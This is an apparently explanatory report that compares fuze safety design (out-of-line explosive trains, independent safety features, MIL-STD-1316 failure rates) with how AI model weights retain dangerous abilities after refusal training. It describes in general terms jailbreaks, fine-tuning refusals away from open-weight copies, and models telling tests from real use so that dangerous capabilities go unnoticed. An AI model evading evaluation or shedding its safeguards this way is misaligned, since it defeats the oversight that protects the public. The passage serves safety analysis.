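# Interrupted explosive trains in fuzes and capabilities that remain in AI model weights

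## What does a fuze control, and where does a language model keep its abilities?

A fuze sets off a munition's explosive charge at the right moment and keeps it from going off at any other time. Many fuzes prevent unintended detonation physically. A barrier or a displaced component separates the small, sensitive explosive that starts the detonation from the large charge that does the damage, and the path between them opens only after launch. Engineers call this arrangement an interrupted, or out-of-line, explosive train.

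Large language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem. A model that has learned enough chemistry, biology and programming to be useful may also be able to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore train it to refuse such requests. This training changes how the model responds but leaves the ability in place, and people have found several ways to recover it. Whether a refusal serves the same function as the barrier in a fuze affects practical decisions, especially about who may safely hold a copy of the model.

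### The work of a fuze

*Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a briefing from the US Army's fuze management office, defines a fuze as a device "designed to control the initiation of a main charge". The fuze has to keep the munition safe throughout its life, from assembly, storage and transport to possible recovery and disposal. It also has to control arming, by preventing detonation until the munition reaches the desired time or position, and then sense the target or the chosen moment and set off the warhead. A shell can be stored for years and fly for less than a minute, so the fuze spends nearly all of that life keeping it safe.

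The rules grew out of accidents. According to the U.S. Army's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), most of the rules were written after soldiers and civilians had died. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and usually had no break in the explosive train, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions before a fuze could arm. The American criteria are now in the military standard MIL-STD-1316, whose current revision, F, dates from 2017. Work on revision G has started.

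The main charge is the explosive that produces the munition's intended effect. Designers want it to be hard to set off so that a dropped shell does not explode, but this also means that a weak electrical pulse or the tap of a firing pin cannot start it. The explosive train builds that weak signal into a strong one. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, the edition before the current one, the train begins with the first explosive element and ends in the main charge. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), which draws on thirty years of practice at the US Navy's China Lake laboratory, describes the train as the path of a detonation wave from the most sensitive element, usually a detonator, to the least sensitive, usually the warhead. Energy increases along this path.

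The initiator is the first part of the train and turns firing energy into the first detonation. The older standard defined it loosely as any device that can directly cause the train to function. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, presented that definition alongside a longer one then planned for revision F. The longer definition includes the first explosive element and every component that converts the firing energy, even one in a physically separate module. In effect, this stops a designer from moving a sensitive part into another module and then declaring the rest insensitive. Where one draws the boundary of a device determines what one can claim about its safety, and the same is true of AI models.

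Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, a fuze is armed when "any firing stimulus can produce fuze function". The standard sets one measurable threshold for arming in trains with a physical break and another for trains without one. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) quotes a passage of revision F that contains both thresholds. Until launch, the fuze is kept unarmed by safety features, which are elements or groups of elements that prevent unintended arming or functioning. The most tangible safety feature is a barrier in the train. A designer may omit the barrier only if every explosive in the train is insensitive and the firing energy is strictly controlled.

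Fowler counted a fuze that arms by accident as a safety failure whether or not anything explodes. Being armed is therefore a condition of the device that an engineer can check for without waiting for a detonation. A fuze must also fire reliably. Fowler put the tolerable rate of safety failures at one in a million and wrote that customers may demand reliability of up to 0.995, with 90% confidence. The two demands conflict, because a change that makes the device safer does not normally make it more reliable.

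### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model has no component that an engineer could point to as its knowledge of chemistry. It is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another through many layers. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that the model processes examples during training, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Programmers write the training procedure, and the abilities emerge from it. Once training ends, the weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware has the abilities too.

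A language model does most of its learning in pre-training, when developers feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it cannot get good at predicting the next line of a virology textbook without learning some virology. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, published by the AI developer Anthropic and based on research by AE Studio with the company, describes an experimental way of confining a subject to one part of a network, because knowledge otherwise spreads across all of it. In an ordinary model, the numbers that help complete a sentence about vaccines also help complete one about pathogens, so nobody can cleanly remove the dangerous material.

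Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad information but few settled habits in using it. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means adapting a trained model by training it on additional data. Developers may fine-tune the model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans, or reward the answers that human raters prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests during this stage.

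As a first approximation, pre-training gives a language model its abilities and post-training selects which of them it shows, but post-training also adds abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, for instance from rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

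The amount of training data still favours the simple picture in many cases. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, and so few examples could hardly teach a difficult subject from scratch. More likely, they drew out and organised what the weights already held. If so, a small amount of training can greatly change what a model does while adding little to what it could already do, and this ought to worry anyone who relies on a small amount of training to hold an ability back.

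### Having an ability and showing it

A capability is the ability to perform a type of task, whether or not the model shows it when asked. Models often don't show capabilities they have. For example, a model may fail at a problem under one wording and solve it under another, or decline to answer a question that it could answer correctly. Performance on any one test is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, which may be somewhat higher.

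Elicitation is any effort, from prompting to fine-tuning, to make a model show what it can do. Evaluators use it to learn how dangerous a model could be before its developer releases it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Attackers use the same tools to cause harm.

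One such tool is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain harmful output. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, and anyone who can type a message can attempt one. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it requires either a copy of them or a fine-tuning service that the developer offers to customers. Neither method has to supply the dangerous knowledge if the model already has it.

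These methods defeat safeguards such as refusal training, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and rules about who may use a model. Refusal training changes the weights, while a classifier is part of what Bengio and colleagues call the system, the finished product that a developer builds around a model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A person who obtains only the weights therefore gets the refusal training but not the classifiers.

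Anthropic acknowledges in a post that refusal training and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs without changing the knowledge stored in the model, and that a determined attacker may still get past them to reach it. The admission carries some weight because Anthropic relies on both in its own products, although the post also proposes a possible alternative.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

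How much this matters depends on where the weights are. Many of the most capable models are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send in text and receive text back. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model, and see who is using it and for what. If a new jailbreak circulates, the developer can change the model or its filters for every user at once.

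An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. They can then run it on private hardware, study it, alter it and pass it on. "Open-weight" covers less than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. There are good reasons to publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money adapt one to a neglected language or keep sensitive records on their own machines. Outside researchers can also examine the model far more closely than they could through a chat window.

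Publishing a model's weights, however, is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but that motivated users will find the file elsewhere. The developer cannot force a fix onto copies already in circulation or see what people do with them. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune away the refusals or delete the code that filters harmful output. The best open-weight models are also capable. Using figures from 2025, Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

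There are several degrees of access between a fully private model and a fully public one. Some developers offer only a chat application, others let customers' programs call the model, and some also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without seeing its weights. A hosted model may therefore be open to retraining too, though under the developer's supervision. Hosting protects a model only while its weights stay on the developer's servers, because a thief who copied them would have everything that a download provides.

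### A provisional mapping

The munition and the model seem to correspond roughly. The capability is like the main charge, which is present at full strength from the start but does nothing most of the time. The harmful request is like the initiator, a small input that can release something much larger. The safeguard is like the barrier between them. This comparison is this report's own argument, not established doctrine in either field, and none of the works cited above makes it. It is also loose in places, most obviously because the initiator is part of the munition, while a request comes from outside the model and can be made by anyone, in any words.

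Even so, the mapping helps clarify what a barrier is for. According to Fowler, the barrier stops the detonation wave from travelling on even if the detonator fires. The main charge therefore does not explode, even when the detonator has gone off completely.

In the worst case for a language model, a harmful request arrives in the most effective wording anyone could find. If the model has only refusal training, the same weights that hold the answer process the request, and a refusal is one of their possible outputs. The training makes a refusal likely and the answer unlikely, but it puts no barrier between the request and the knowledge. A classifier on the developer's server looks more like a barrier because it can stop an answer that the model has already written, but it works only when it classifies the answer as dangerous, and only for people who reach the model through that server.

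By analogy with a fuze, a model is also armed when a harmful request would be enough to bring out the harmful ability, whether or not anyone has made the request. An open-weight copy is armed from the moment its holder trains the refusals away, even if it sits unused on a disk. A copy that still refuses, but is held by someone able to retrain it, is harder to classify, because it will refuse the next dangerous question even though the same file contains everything needed to answer it. Whether one calls such a copy safe depends on whether its safeguard breaks the path from a harmful request to harm or only discourages the use of that path.

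## How does an out-of-line explosive train keep a munition safe?

In a fuze with an out-of-line train, at least two safety features hold the barrier in place, and a delay keeps the fuze unarmed until the munition is far enough from the people who launched it. Any of these can fail, so the American standard limits how often they may do so, and much of a fuze engineer's work is showing that a design stays within those limits.

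### The barrier

The detonator has to be sensitive, and Fowler gave two reasons why it may fire by accident. Most surroundings contain enough energy to fire it, and its primary explosives, the most sensitive kind, can react to shock or heat. Designers cannot remove this risk, so they assume the detonator may fire at any time and make sure that it does not set off the rest of the explosive train if it does.

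The barrier is part of the fuze's safety and arming device, which keeps the munition unarmed until launch and arms it afterwards. If the detonator fires early, the munition loses its means of firing but does not explode.

The barrier keeps a munition safe only if the explosives beyond it are much harder to set off than the detonator. Corbin (1967), in *The Navy's Plans for Design Safety of Fuzes*, reported that the US Navy had long judged these explosives by comparison with a single reference explosive, a rule that became harder to apply as chemists developed new compounds. A Navy working group proposed replacing it with eight tests, all of which an explosive had to pass, including tests for impact, friction, static electricity and fire.

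A barrier can also be missing because someone forgot to install it. The danger depends on where the detonator sits. If it points straight at the next explosive element with only the barrier in between, a worker who leaves out the barrier has built an armed fuze that may look finished. Fowler wrote that a design with this layout must include a positive means of preventing assembly without a properly placed barrier, such as parts that will not fit together without it.

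In another layout, the barrier is a moving part that the detonation needs to reach the next element, for instance because the part also carries a link of the train. Leaving the barrier out permanently breaks the train and produces a dud. This is a reliability problem but endangers nobody at the launcher, so a single barrier is acceptable. At least two safety features must still hold the barrier in place, because it can move once installed.

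### Two locks and a delay

Fowler illustrated the danger with a barrier that a spring pulls towards the open position and a single lock holds back. If the lock fails, the spring arms the fuze. Engineers call this a single-point failure, meaning that one broken element defeats the whole system. The remedy is to have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own and each released by a different environment. An environment here is a physical condition that the fuze can detect, such as acceleration or the pressure of the air rushing past. At least one feature must respond to something that happens after the munition has begun to move, or after launch.

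The best environment for this purpose occurs only during or after launch. Sauerlaender wrote in *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices* (2001) that fuze engineers regard the choice of environments as the largest single contribution to safety, but that very few usable ones are unique to launch. Designers often have to distinguish a real launch from other events by its strength or duration. For example, a dropped shell undergoes a violent but very short shock, whereas a rocket motor pushes for longer. Bombs are harder to deal with than guided missiles because they meet few conditions that occur only after release, and according to Fowler their safety systems tend to be much more complex as a result.

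How the environment acts on the lock also matters. Sauerlaender preferred acceleration to move a lock directly. The alternative is to convert the acceleration into an electrical signal, amplify and process it, and convert it back into motion. Each step adds parts that can fail and places where a stray signal can enter. For similar reasons, Fowler warned against relying on conditions that the weapon itself creates. A battery meant to start at launch may start by accident in a warehouse, and a lock that responds to its voltage will then open.

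In one missile fuze that Fowler described, a launch signal releases the first lock and air pressure in flight releases the second. The part carrying the explosive begins to turn only after both locks release, and a mechanism slows it to delay the train's alignment. This arming delay has to last until the munition leaves the safe-separation envelope, the space around the launcher within which an explosion would endanger the crew.

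According to Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, the Army's reviewers define safe separation as the distance at which the crew has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being hit by a fragment that has a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin. This distance depends on how the munition breaks up, not on how the fuze works, so the designer has to fit the arming delay to it. Fowler noted that some applications need a compromise, because a target that can shoot back also endangers the crew.

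If the expected conditions never occur, the fuze stays safe and the munition lands without exploding. Fowler counted this as correct operation, although whoever fired the munition may consider it a failure.

### The permitted failure rates

The limits vary with the phase of the munition's life. The figures below come from *MIL-STD-1316E*, the 1998 revision of the standard.

| Phase | Failure to prevent arming | Failure to prevent functioning |
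|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence begins | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the start of the arming sequence, or from tube exit, to safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Revision F has since replaced revision E, but the 2024 U.S. Army briefing, which lists revision F among its references, contains the same figures. The limits on arming loosen during launch, presumably because some locks have by then opened as intended. The limit on functioning stays at one in a million until the munition has left the tube, since an explosion inside a gun could kill the crew.

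The one-in-a-million figure has a fairly informal origin. *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003) traces it to the minutes of a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army ammunition centre. The participants wanted a reasonably good chance that nobody would die in firing the whole stockpile of an item. They estimated that if two independent safety features each failed once in 2,500 times, both would fail together once in five million times. The exact figure is once in 6.25 million, so their rounding was cautious.

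Gladstone thought the one-in-a-million requirement was orders of magnitude stricter than the risks people accept in daily and military life, and compared it with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a traffic accident each year. He explained the difference by saying that soldiers accept being shot at but not being hurt by their own weapons. Another explanation is that the traffic figure is per person per year, while the fuze figure is per fuze, and armies own a great many fuzes. A stockpile of one million fuzes, all exactly at the limit, would produce one failure on average and would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The requirement therefore does not seem excessive given what the 1965 meeting wanted.

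### Why the safety features must be independent

Nobody can easily show by testing that a fuze fails less than once in a million times. Fowler explained that the requirement for two features makes the task manageable, because each feature then needs to meet a rate of only 1 in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the features fail independently. The chance that features A and B both fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. An engineer can use B's ordinary rate of 1 in 1,000 for the second factor only if A's failure does not make B's failure more likely.

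A small shared cause of failure is enough to push the risk over the limit. Suppose that each feature still fails once in 1,000 times, but that 1% of these failures come from an event that defeats both features together. That event has a probability of 10 in a million. Separate failures coincide about once in a million times, so the total is roughly 11 in a million, eleven times the limit. If the shared event accounts for 10% of the failures, the total rises to about 101 in a million. Better locks would hardly help in either case, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared event. If every failure has a shared cause, the second feature adds no safety and the fuze fails once in 1,000 times.

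Shared causes of failure can be hard to see. Fowler gave the example of an electronic device that requires signals from two different launch events. The events are unrelated, but both signals reach the device as a steady voltage, so a single stray voltage on the input lines can imitate both. He also mentioned two mechanical locks that may both fail if the housing they depend on breaks.

The Army's review board applies the principle strictly. According to Janow, it would normally reject a design with two locks released by setback, the rearward force on the parts of an accelerating shell, even if the locks were physically separate. The board also does not treat velocity and acceleration as different environments. It makes an exception for multistage rockets, where separate periods of thrust, with a fixed time window between them, can release separate locks.

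Corbin had given the underlying reason in 1967. Engineers often duplicate a component to make a system more reliable, which protects well against the occasional defective part, or "lemon", as he called it. But safety features fail mostly because of accidents, and a crash violent enough to open one lock will probably open an identical lock beside it. Corbin therefore recommended different safety features, chosen so that no single environment could defeat all of them.

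In his 2012 briefing on the draft of revision F, Janow distinguished two terms that people often confuse. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as heat, makes two or more components fail, perhaps in different ways. In a common-mode failure, components fail in the same way, perhaps from different causes. Fowler had used "common mode" for both. The distinction matters when calculating the probability that two components both fail. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities is correct for two switches that jam for unrelated reasons, because those failures are independent, but not when a fire melts one component and short-circuits another.

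Engineers look for such connections with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that would lead to an accident. The probabilities of the faults multiply if they must all occur together, and roughly add if any one is enough. According to the U.S. Army briefing, a calculation that rests on probabilities below one in a trillion "misses the point of the analysis". Four supposedly independent safety features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, would already reach one in a trillion on paper.

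For parts that are too complicated to analyse, such as software, the same briefing recommends assuming that the part fails every time and checking whether the rest of the fuze still meets the limit. If it does, the engineer doesn't need to estimate how reliable that part is.

### Measuring the interruption

All of this assumes that the barrier would stop a detonation if the locks held it in place. Fowler wrote that designers should demonstrate this by testing and also express it as a number. The Navy had earlier used a simpler test of detonator safety, and Corbin described the more thorough methods its working group wanted, which would show how much margin a barrier had. A few successful firings don't show whether a barrier is far stronger than necessary or only just held.

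The tests are in MIL-STD-331, a companion standard first issued in 1951. The Department of Defense (2017) published revision D a few months before the current fuze standard. Engineers use the Primary Explosive Component Safety Test to determine how effective the interruption is in an unarmed fuze.

If the barrier moves away gradually, one number cannot describe its effectiveness, because it stops being a barrier somewhere between fully closed and fully open. The fuze becomes armed at that point, even if the designer intended a different one. Engineers therefore carry out a progressive arming test, which measures how effective the barrier is at each position. They must present the results, and justify their choice of test strategy, to the safety authority of the service concerned. Combined with the barrier's speed, the results show whether the munition will have reached safe separation before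 the barrier stops working. They also show how far rough handling could shift the barrier before the fuze counts as armed.

Engineers can also test the locks one at a time. The draft of revision F that Janow presented in 2012 called for "subverted safety testing", in which, broadly, testers disable one safety feature and see whether the others hold. In an example from his overview of the review board, a design used a small tab to block the barrier, which did not meet the usual preference for a proper lock. The board accepted the design partly because the tab had survived severe shaking and tumbling with the other lock missing.

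### The limits of a clean record

The most impressive evidence for this fuze design is the record of the Mark Series, a family of US Navy safety and arming devices that rely on launch acceleration. According to Fowler, the Navy had put more than 175,000 of them into service since 1957 without a safety failure. That is too few devices to prove that they meet the one-in-a-million requirement.

Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, called the rule of three. If each device fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures among *n* devices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, and for large *n* the answer is very close to 3/*n*. For the Mark Series,

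3 / 175,000 ≈ 0.000017,

or about 1.7 in 100,000. The record therefore rules out rates above this figure, which is seventeen times the permitted one. Even if the true rate were ten times the limit, the Navy would have had about a 17% chance of seeing no failures. To establish one in a million in this way it would need about three million devices and no accidents.

The calculation also overstates the evidence for safety, because it counts every device as an equally good test. Most of them were probably stored properly and never went through the fires, falls and collisions that the safety features are meant to withstand.

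If two safety features are independent, each can be tested separately. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that a feature fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so supporting a combined rate of one in a million takes about 6,000 trials instead of an impossible three million. But separate tests will not reveal a cause that defeats both features. Engineers have to examine the structure of the device and argue from it that no such cause exists, and the one-in-a-million figure is only as reliable as that argument.

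Fowler said it was not feasible to demonstrate such a rate by testing finished devices. The system he described relied mainly on design review and on inspections during manufacture. An independent facility also tested 15 devices from each production lot of 151 to 500, often under extreme conditions, but he conceded that this sample was not statistically adequate to describe the lot.

In one example he gave, someone accidentally hardened the surface of a latch during heat treatment, and the technician did not report the mistake. The latch developed cracks too small to see readily and broke in drop and safety tests, even though the unit had passed everything that MIL-STD-331 required. Nobody had seen this problem before, so no list of known failures would have included it. The U.S. Army briefing likewise warns that systems keep failing in new ways despite rigorous analysis, and that most of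 these failures involve human factors.

Corbin argued that the number is meaningful, though he admitted that measuring it might not be practical. He defined "unsafety" as the probability of suffering the destructive force of one's own weapon before intended launch and safe separation. He thought the difficulty of measuring it made sound engineering more necessary, since nobody could count on a measurement to reveal a bad design. Similarly, according to the Army briefing, the main purpose of the fault tree is to show that the design has no single-point failures. An engineer can check that without knowing any of the probabilities to six decimal places.

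### The hazard that remains before arming

A munition is hazardous even before its fuze is armed. The main charge is in place at full strength from the moment of assembly, and a fire or a violent impact can set it off without the fuze. Until the fuze is armed, there is no path from a sensitive initiator to that charge.

A barrier therefore protects against small disturbances that might fire the detonator, such as static electricity or a knock. These are by far the more common kind, so the protection is valuable, but it does not shield the main charge from a burning truck. Corbin lists collisions, overturning and fire as hazards during transport, and fires and storms as hazards during storage. All of these can happen while the fuze is in perfect order. The limit that *MIL-STD-1316E* sets for the period before the arming sequence begins covers functioning "irrespective of arming", so it includes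 explosions in which the fuze never armed.

A munition needs separate protection against heat. Engineers call an explosion caused by heating "cook-off", which is fast when flames reach the munition and slow when its surroundings warm up gradually. The DOD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group's *Joint Ordnance Test Procedure (JOTP)-050A* (2019) sets safety criteria for devices that deal with both kinds. These devices are needed because an unarmed munition can still be dangerous. Fowler wrote more generally that all explosives are "inherently hazardous" and that a safety and arming device reduces the hazard to an acceptable level.

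### From the wartime rule to revision F

The requirement for two different environments dates from the Second World War, but a common American standard took about another 25 years. According to Corbin, the Navy issued a statement of basic safety objectives in 1953 and left it unchanged for more than a decade, while engineers developed much better methods for reliability. A working group reviewed the objectives in 1965, and its recommendations led to the first MIL-STD-1316, which the Navy published as an interim document in June 1967.

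That first policy required a physical break in any train that contained sensitive explosives. It set three other features only as objectives, because the group recognised that some designs could not meet them: two independent arming mechanisms, the use of an environment after launch, and a failure rate below one in a million. By revision E all three had become requirements, with a few qualifications.

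The Army issued its own standard, MIL-STD-332, in May 1969. The catalogue record of the Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1971) shows that revision A of MIL-STD-1316, dated September 1970, replaced both documents. Revisions B, C and D followed in 1977, 1984 and 1991, and revision E in 1998. *MIL-STD-1316E* excludes some munitions, including nuclear weapons, hand grenades and munitions placed by hand.

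According to Janow, by 2012 designers had to satisfy both revision E and a newer NATO standard, and he presented revision F as a way to combine them. The Department of Defense published *MIL-STD-1316F* (2017) in August 2017. Its foreword lists a new definition of common-cause failures, additional evaluation of the failure rate, references to guidance on counterfeit electronics and cybersecurity, and significant changes to the rules for fuzes that have no barrier in the train. A validation notice, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023), followed in February 2023.

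## Why can some fuzes do without a physical barrier?

A fuze needs a barrier because its detonator is easy to set off by accident. If designers can start the explosive train without a sensitive detonator, the barrier is unnecessary. According to the foreword of *MIL-STD-1316E*, fuzes historically kept sensitive explosives behind a physical break, until solid-state electronics and better initiators offered an alternative. This alternative, the non-interrupted or in-line train, keeps every element permanently in position to set off the next.

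The appeal of electronic fuzes is mostly practical. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems*, a manufacturer's leaflet, points out that an electronic fuze has no moving parts to stick or break, takes up less space, and lets the maker test all the electronics in every unit, whereas fully testing a mechanical fuze destroys part of it. Fowler, who had no commercial interest in fuzes, warned that as designs became more complex, engineers were more likely to overlook basic principles such as the independence of safety features.

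### What takes the barrier's place

An in-line train may contain only approved insensitive explosives. According to Fowler, a candidate has to pass a long series of tests and win the endorsement of all the US services, which normally takes several years. Even a small change to an approved explosive requires requalifying it. In 2019, the DOD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group applied the same list of approved explosives to devices that protect munitions from heat. These explosives are still dangerous, but according to Fowler they become hazardous only when a particular stimulus is present. Compounds that are highly hazardous in themselves may not go in line.

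Out-of-line fuzes depend on the same explosives, which lead from the barrier to the main charge with nothing in between. Every fuze is therefore in-line from some point onwards, and a fuze without a barrier is in-line from the start of the train.

The initiator must also be hard to fire. If it is electrical, it must not respond to less than 500 volts. The usual choice is the exploding foil initiator, which contains no primary explosive and needs a specific, powerful electrical pulse to fire. Fowler wrote in 1999 that all in-line warhead fuzes used it instead of the traditional hot-wire detonator.

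Finally, the fuze must keep that pulse away from the initiator until it has verified a launch. It does this with energy breaks, usually switches, which stop firing energy from building up or reaching the initiator. The Navy guidelines that Fowler cited require at least two energy breaks, each controlled by an independent safety feature. With only one, a single fault could arm the fuze.

A designer can also build a fuze that has no firing energy before launch. Revision C of the standard, which Janow quoted in his overview of the Army's review board, allowed a fuze to collect this energy from the environment after launch, provided that none of it reached the initiator until the fuze had verified a proper launch and safe separation. The draft of revision F that Janow presented in 2012 likewise gave preference to energy collected after launch over energy stored beforehand.

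### The origin of the 500-volt criterion

The rules for in-line trains changed repeatedly before they settled. Janow traced them through successive editions:

| Year | Rule for in-line electrical initiators |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The Navy banned them, even with approved explosives. |
| 1969 | The Army required at least the same degree of safety as an interrupted train. |
| 1970 | The joint standard admitted exploding bridgewire devices, an early type without primary explosive, if 500 volts could not fire them. |
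| 1977 | The standard dropped these rules and noted that safety requirements for in-line systems had not been established. |
| 1984 | In-line trains returned, with initiators that no signal below 500 volts could fire. |
| 1991 | The limit also covered voltages applied to any accessible part of the installed fuzing system. |

Janow believed that the criterion was meant to keep exploding bridgewire devices out of in-line trains because they respond to low voltages. If so, its purpose had reversed, since the figure first appeared in a clause that allowed these devices in such trains. He rejected a suggestion that the figure came from the 400-volt supply on ships. His own explanation was "Lowest voltage everyone present could agree to". He still advised against changing it, because there was no compelling argument for another figure and a threshold must stay fixed to serve its purpose.

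The negotiated threshold of 500 volts can work well if it is comfortably above any voltage the fuze will meet by accident. The 2012 draft dealt with munitions where it is not. If a munition contains voltages above 500, the designer must show that the safety and arming device and the initiator are insensitive to the highest voltage present, apart from the firing voltage. Safety depends on the margin between the voltage needed to set off the initiator and the voltages around it, and the 500-volt threshold is a convenient way to secure that margin in ordinary cases.

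The tests for these initiators took longer to develop than the initiators themselves. Lienau (1993), in *Exploding Foil Initiator Qualifications*, reported that electronic safety devices had come into use before many of their specifications were complete. The standard for qualifying their initiators had been based mainly on hot-wire devices. According to Ostar-Exel and Picinic, a new American procedure for qualifying in-line initiators was still being ratified in August 2026.

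### Static and dynamic energy breaks

A static break is a switch that closes once and stays closed. Failing closed is one of the two most common ways such a switch fails, and a switch that has failed closed passes energy just as it would if the fuze had detected a launch.

A dynamic break passes usable energy only while it keeps switching, so it blocks the energy if it jams in either position. In Fowler's example, the firing voltage builds up only after the dynamic switch starts to operate, which contradicts his statement that the break must actively function to *prevent* arming. The remaining danger is that something else might drive the switch, so Janow's guidelines ban any clock in the device that runs at a frequency that could drive it.

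The Navy guidelines count two static safety features as equal to one dynamic or one mechanical feature. Designers may combine them in four ways:

- two mechanical features
- one mechanical and one dynamic
- two dynamic
- one dynamic and two static

No permitted combination relies on static switches alone.

In Fowler's example of an electronic fuze, the first launch environment closes one static switch and the second closes the other. Each environment also supplies one of the two signals the dynamic switch needs. After the safe-separation delay, the dynamic switch starts and the firing voltage rises.

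The breaks are only as reliable as the evidence of launch that releases them. Fowler preferred a sensor inside the fuze, connected directly to the safety feature. He advised against using signals from the weapon's guidance computer, because a faulty computer could send the same signals without a launch. If the fuze relied on those signals, the computer would also have to meet the one-in-a-million limit, which is usually too expensive.

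Coding the signal helps, but engineers disagreed about how much. In some designs, a central unit decides when to arm and sends a coded command to several firing units. Critics argued that one command at the wrong moment would arm the warhead too early. Defenders replied that a false command requires two failures, since it must come at the wrong time and carry the right code. Fowler thought only an examination of the finished circuit could settle the matter.

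The required number of breaks has since risen. Janow reports that by 2011 the NATO standard required three, two static and one dynamic. The 2012 draft of revision F called for at least two safety features controlling at least three energy breaks, with at least one of each type. Shortly before revision F was published, Lalbahadur's *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards* listed three mandatory switches among the coming changes. The foreword of the published standard, which Lalbahadur reproduced in 2018, mentions significant changes concerning energy interrupters but gives no number. *Electronic Safe and Arm Device*, a product page from the manufacturer PSEMC, describes a device compatible with revision F that has two static switches and one dynamic switch. The three-break rule therefore very probably remained in the 2017 text, although this evidence does not establish its final wording.

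### Two definitions of "armed"

If a fuze has no barrier, engineers need another way to decide when it is armed. The passage Lalbahadur quoted from Revision F defines "armed" separately for each kind of explosive train.

A fuze with a barrier is armed once the barrier has moved far enough that at least 0.5% of detonations would get past it, judged with 95% confidence. An in-line fuze has no barrier, so its definition of armed depends on stored energy instead. It is armed when the stimulus available to the initiator reaches the maximum no-fire stimulus, which is roughly the most the initiator can receive and still be relied on not to fire.

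Both definitions describe a fuze that is one event away from exploding. In a fuze with a barrier, once the barrier is out of the way, that event is the firing of the detonator. In a fuze without one, once the energy is stored, it is the closing of the final switch, which releases the energy into the initiator. Under both definitions, the fuze counts as armed even if the designer thinks this last event is unlikely.

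Both thresholds are also far below what a working fuze needs. A fuze counts as armed even if its barrier lets only one detonation in 200 through, which would make the weapon nearly useless. The 2012 draft used the same probability for in-line trains, defining the arming threshold as the stimulus at which the initiator has a 0.005 probability of functioning. Fowler had mentioned a probability of one in a million, under which a fuze would count as armed at a lower charge.

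Proving that a barrier is below the limit takes many firings. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence would take about 600 firings at a single barrier position, with no detonation getting through.

### A missing path or a controlled stimulus

Fowler asked whether natural stimuli from the environment could make the device hazardous. He argued that whether a train has a physical break "is not the key safety question". A hot-wire detonator fails Fowler's test because ordinary surroundings can fire it, so it needs a barrier. An exploding foil initiator passes as long as nothing in its surroundings can produce the required pulse. Setting it off by accident is then about as hard as accidentally setting off the insensitive explosive.

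He did not think insensitive explosives were enough, because an in-line fuze can still be unacceptably hazardous if its firing mechanism is poorly controlled. He also expected that future devices might start such explosives without a special pulse, and those devices would need some equivalent means of isolation.

A fuze can therefore be safe because a barrier blocks the path to the main charge, or because the path is complete but requires a stimulus that is rare, specific and controlled. To assess a barrier, an engineer can assume that the detonator has fired and measure what gets past, without asking what fired it. To assess an in-line fuze, the engineer has to consider everything that might supply the pulse, including sources inside the weapon, and do so again whenever the fuze goes into a new munition, because the surroundings change.

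Fowler's question also concerns natural stimuli. It doesn't cover a person who deliberately supplies the correct pulse, and an in-line fuze will respond to that pulse as designed.

The second route suggests a more generous comparison with language models than the barrier did. A model that refuses dangerous requests still holds the knowledge, so it has no equivalent of the barrier. It could still be safe in the way an in-line fuze is, if the inputs that bring the knowledge out were rare, specific and under someone's control. A refusal could therefore be adequate without a barrier, but its defenders would have to show that ordinary users are unlikely to produce such inputs and that determined users cannot obtain them.

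### Whether a fuze can return to safe

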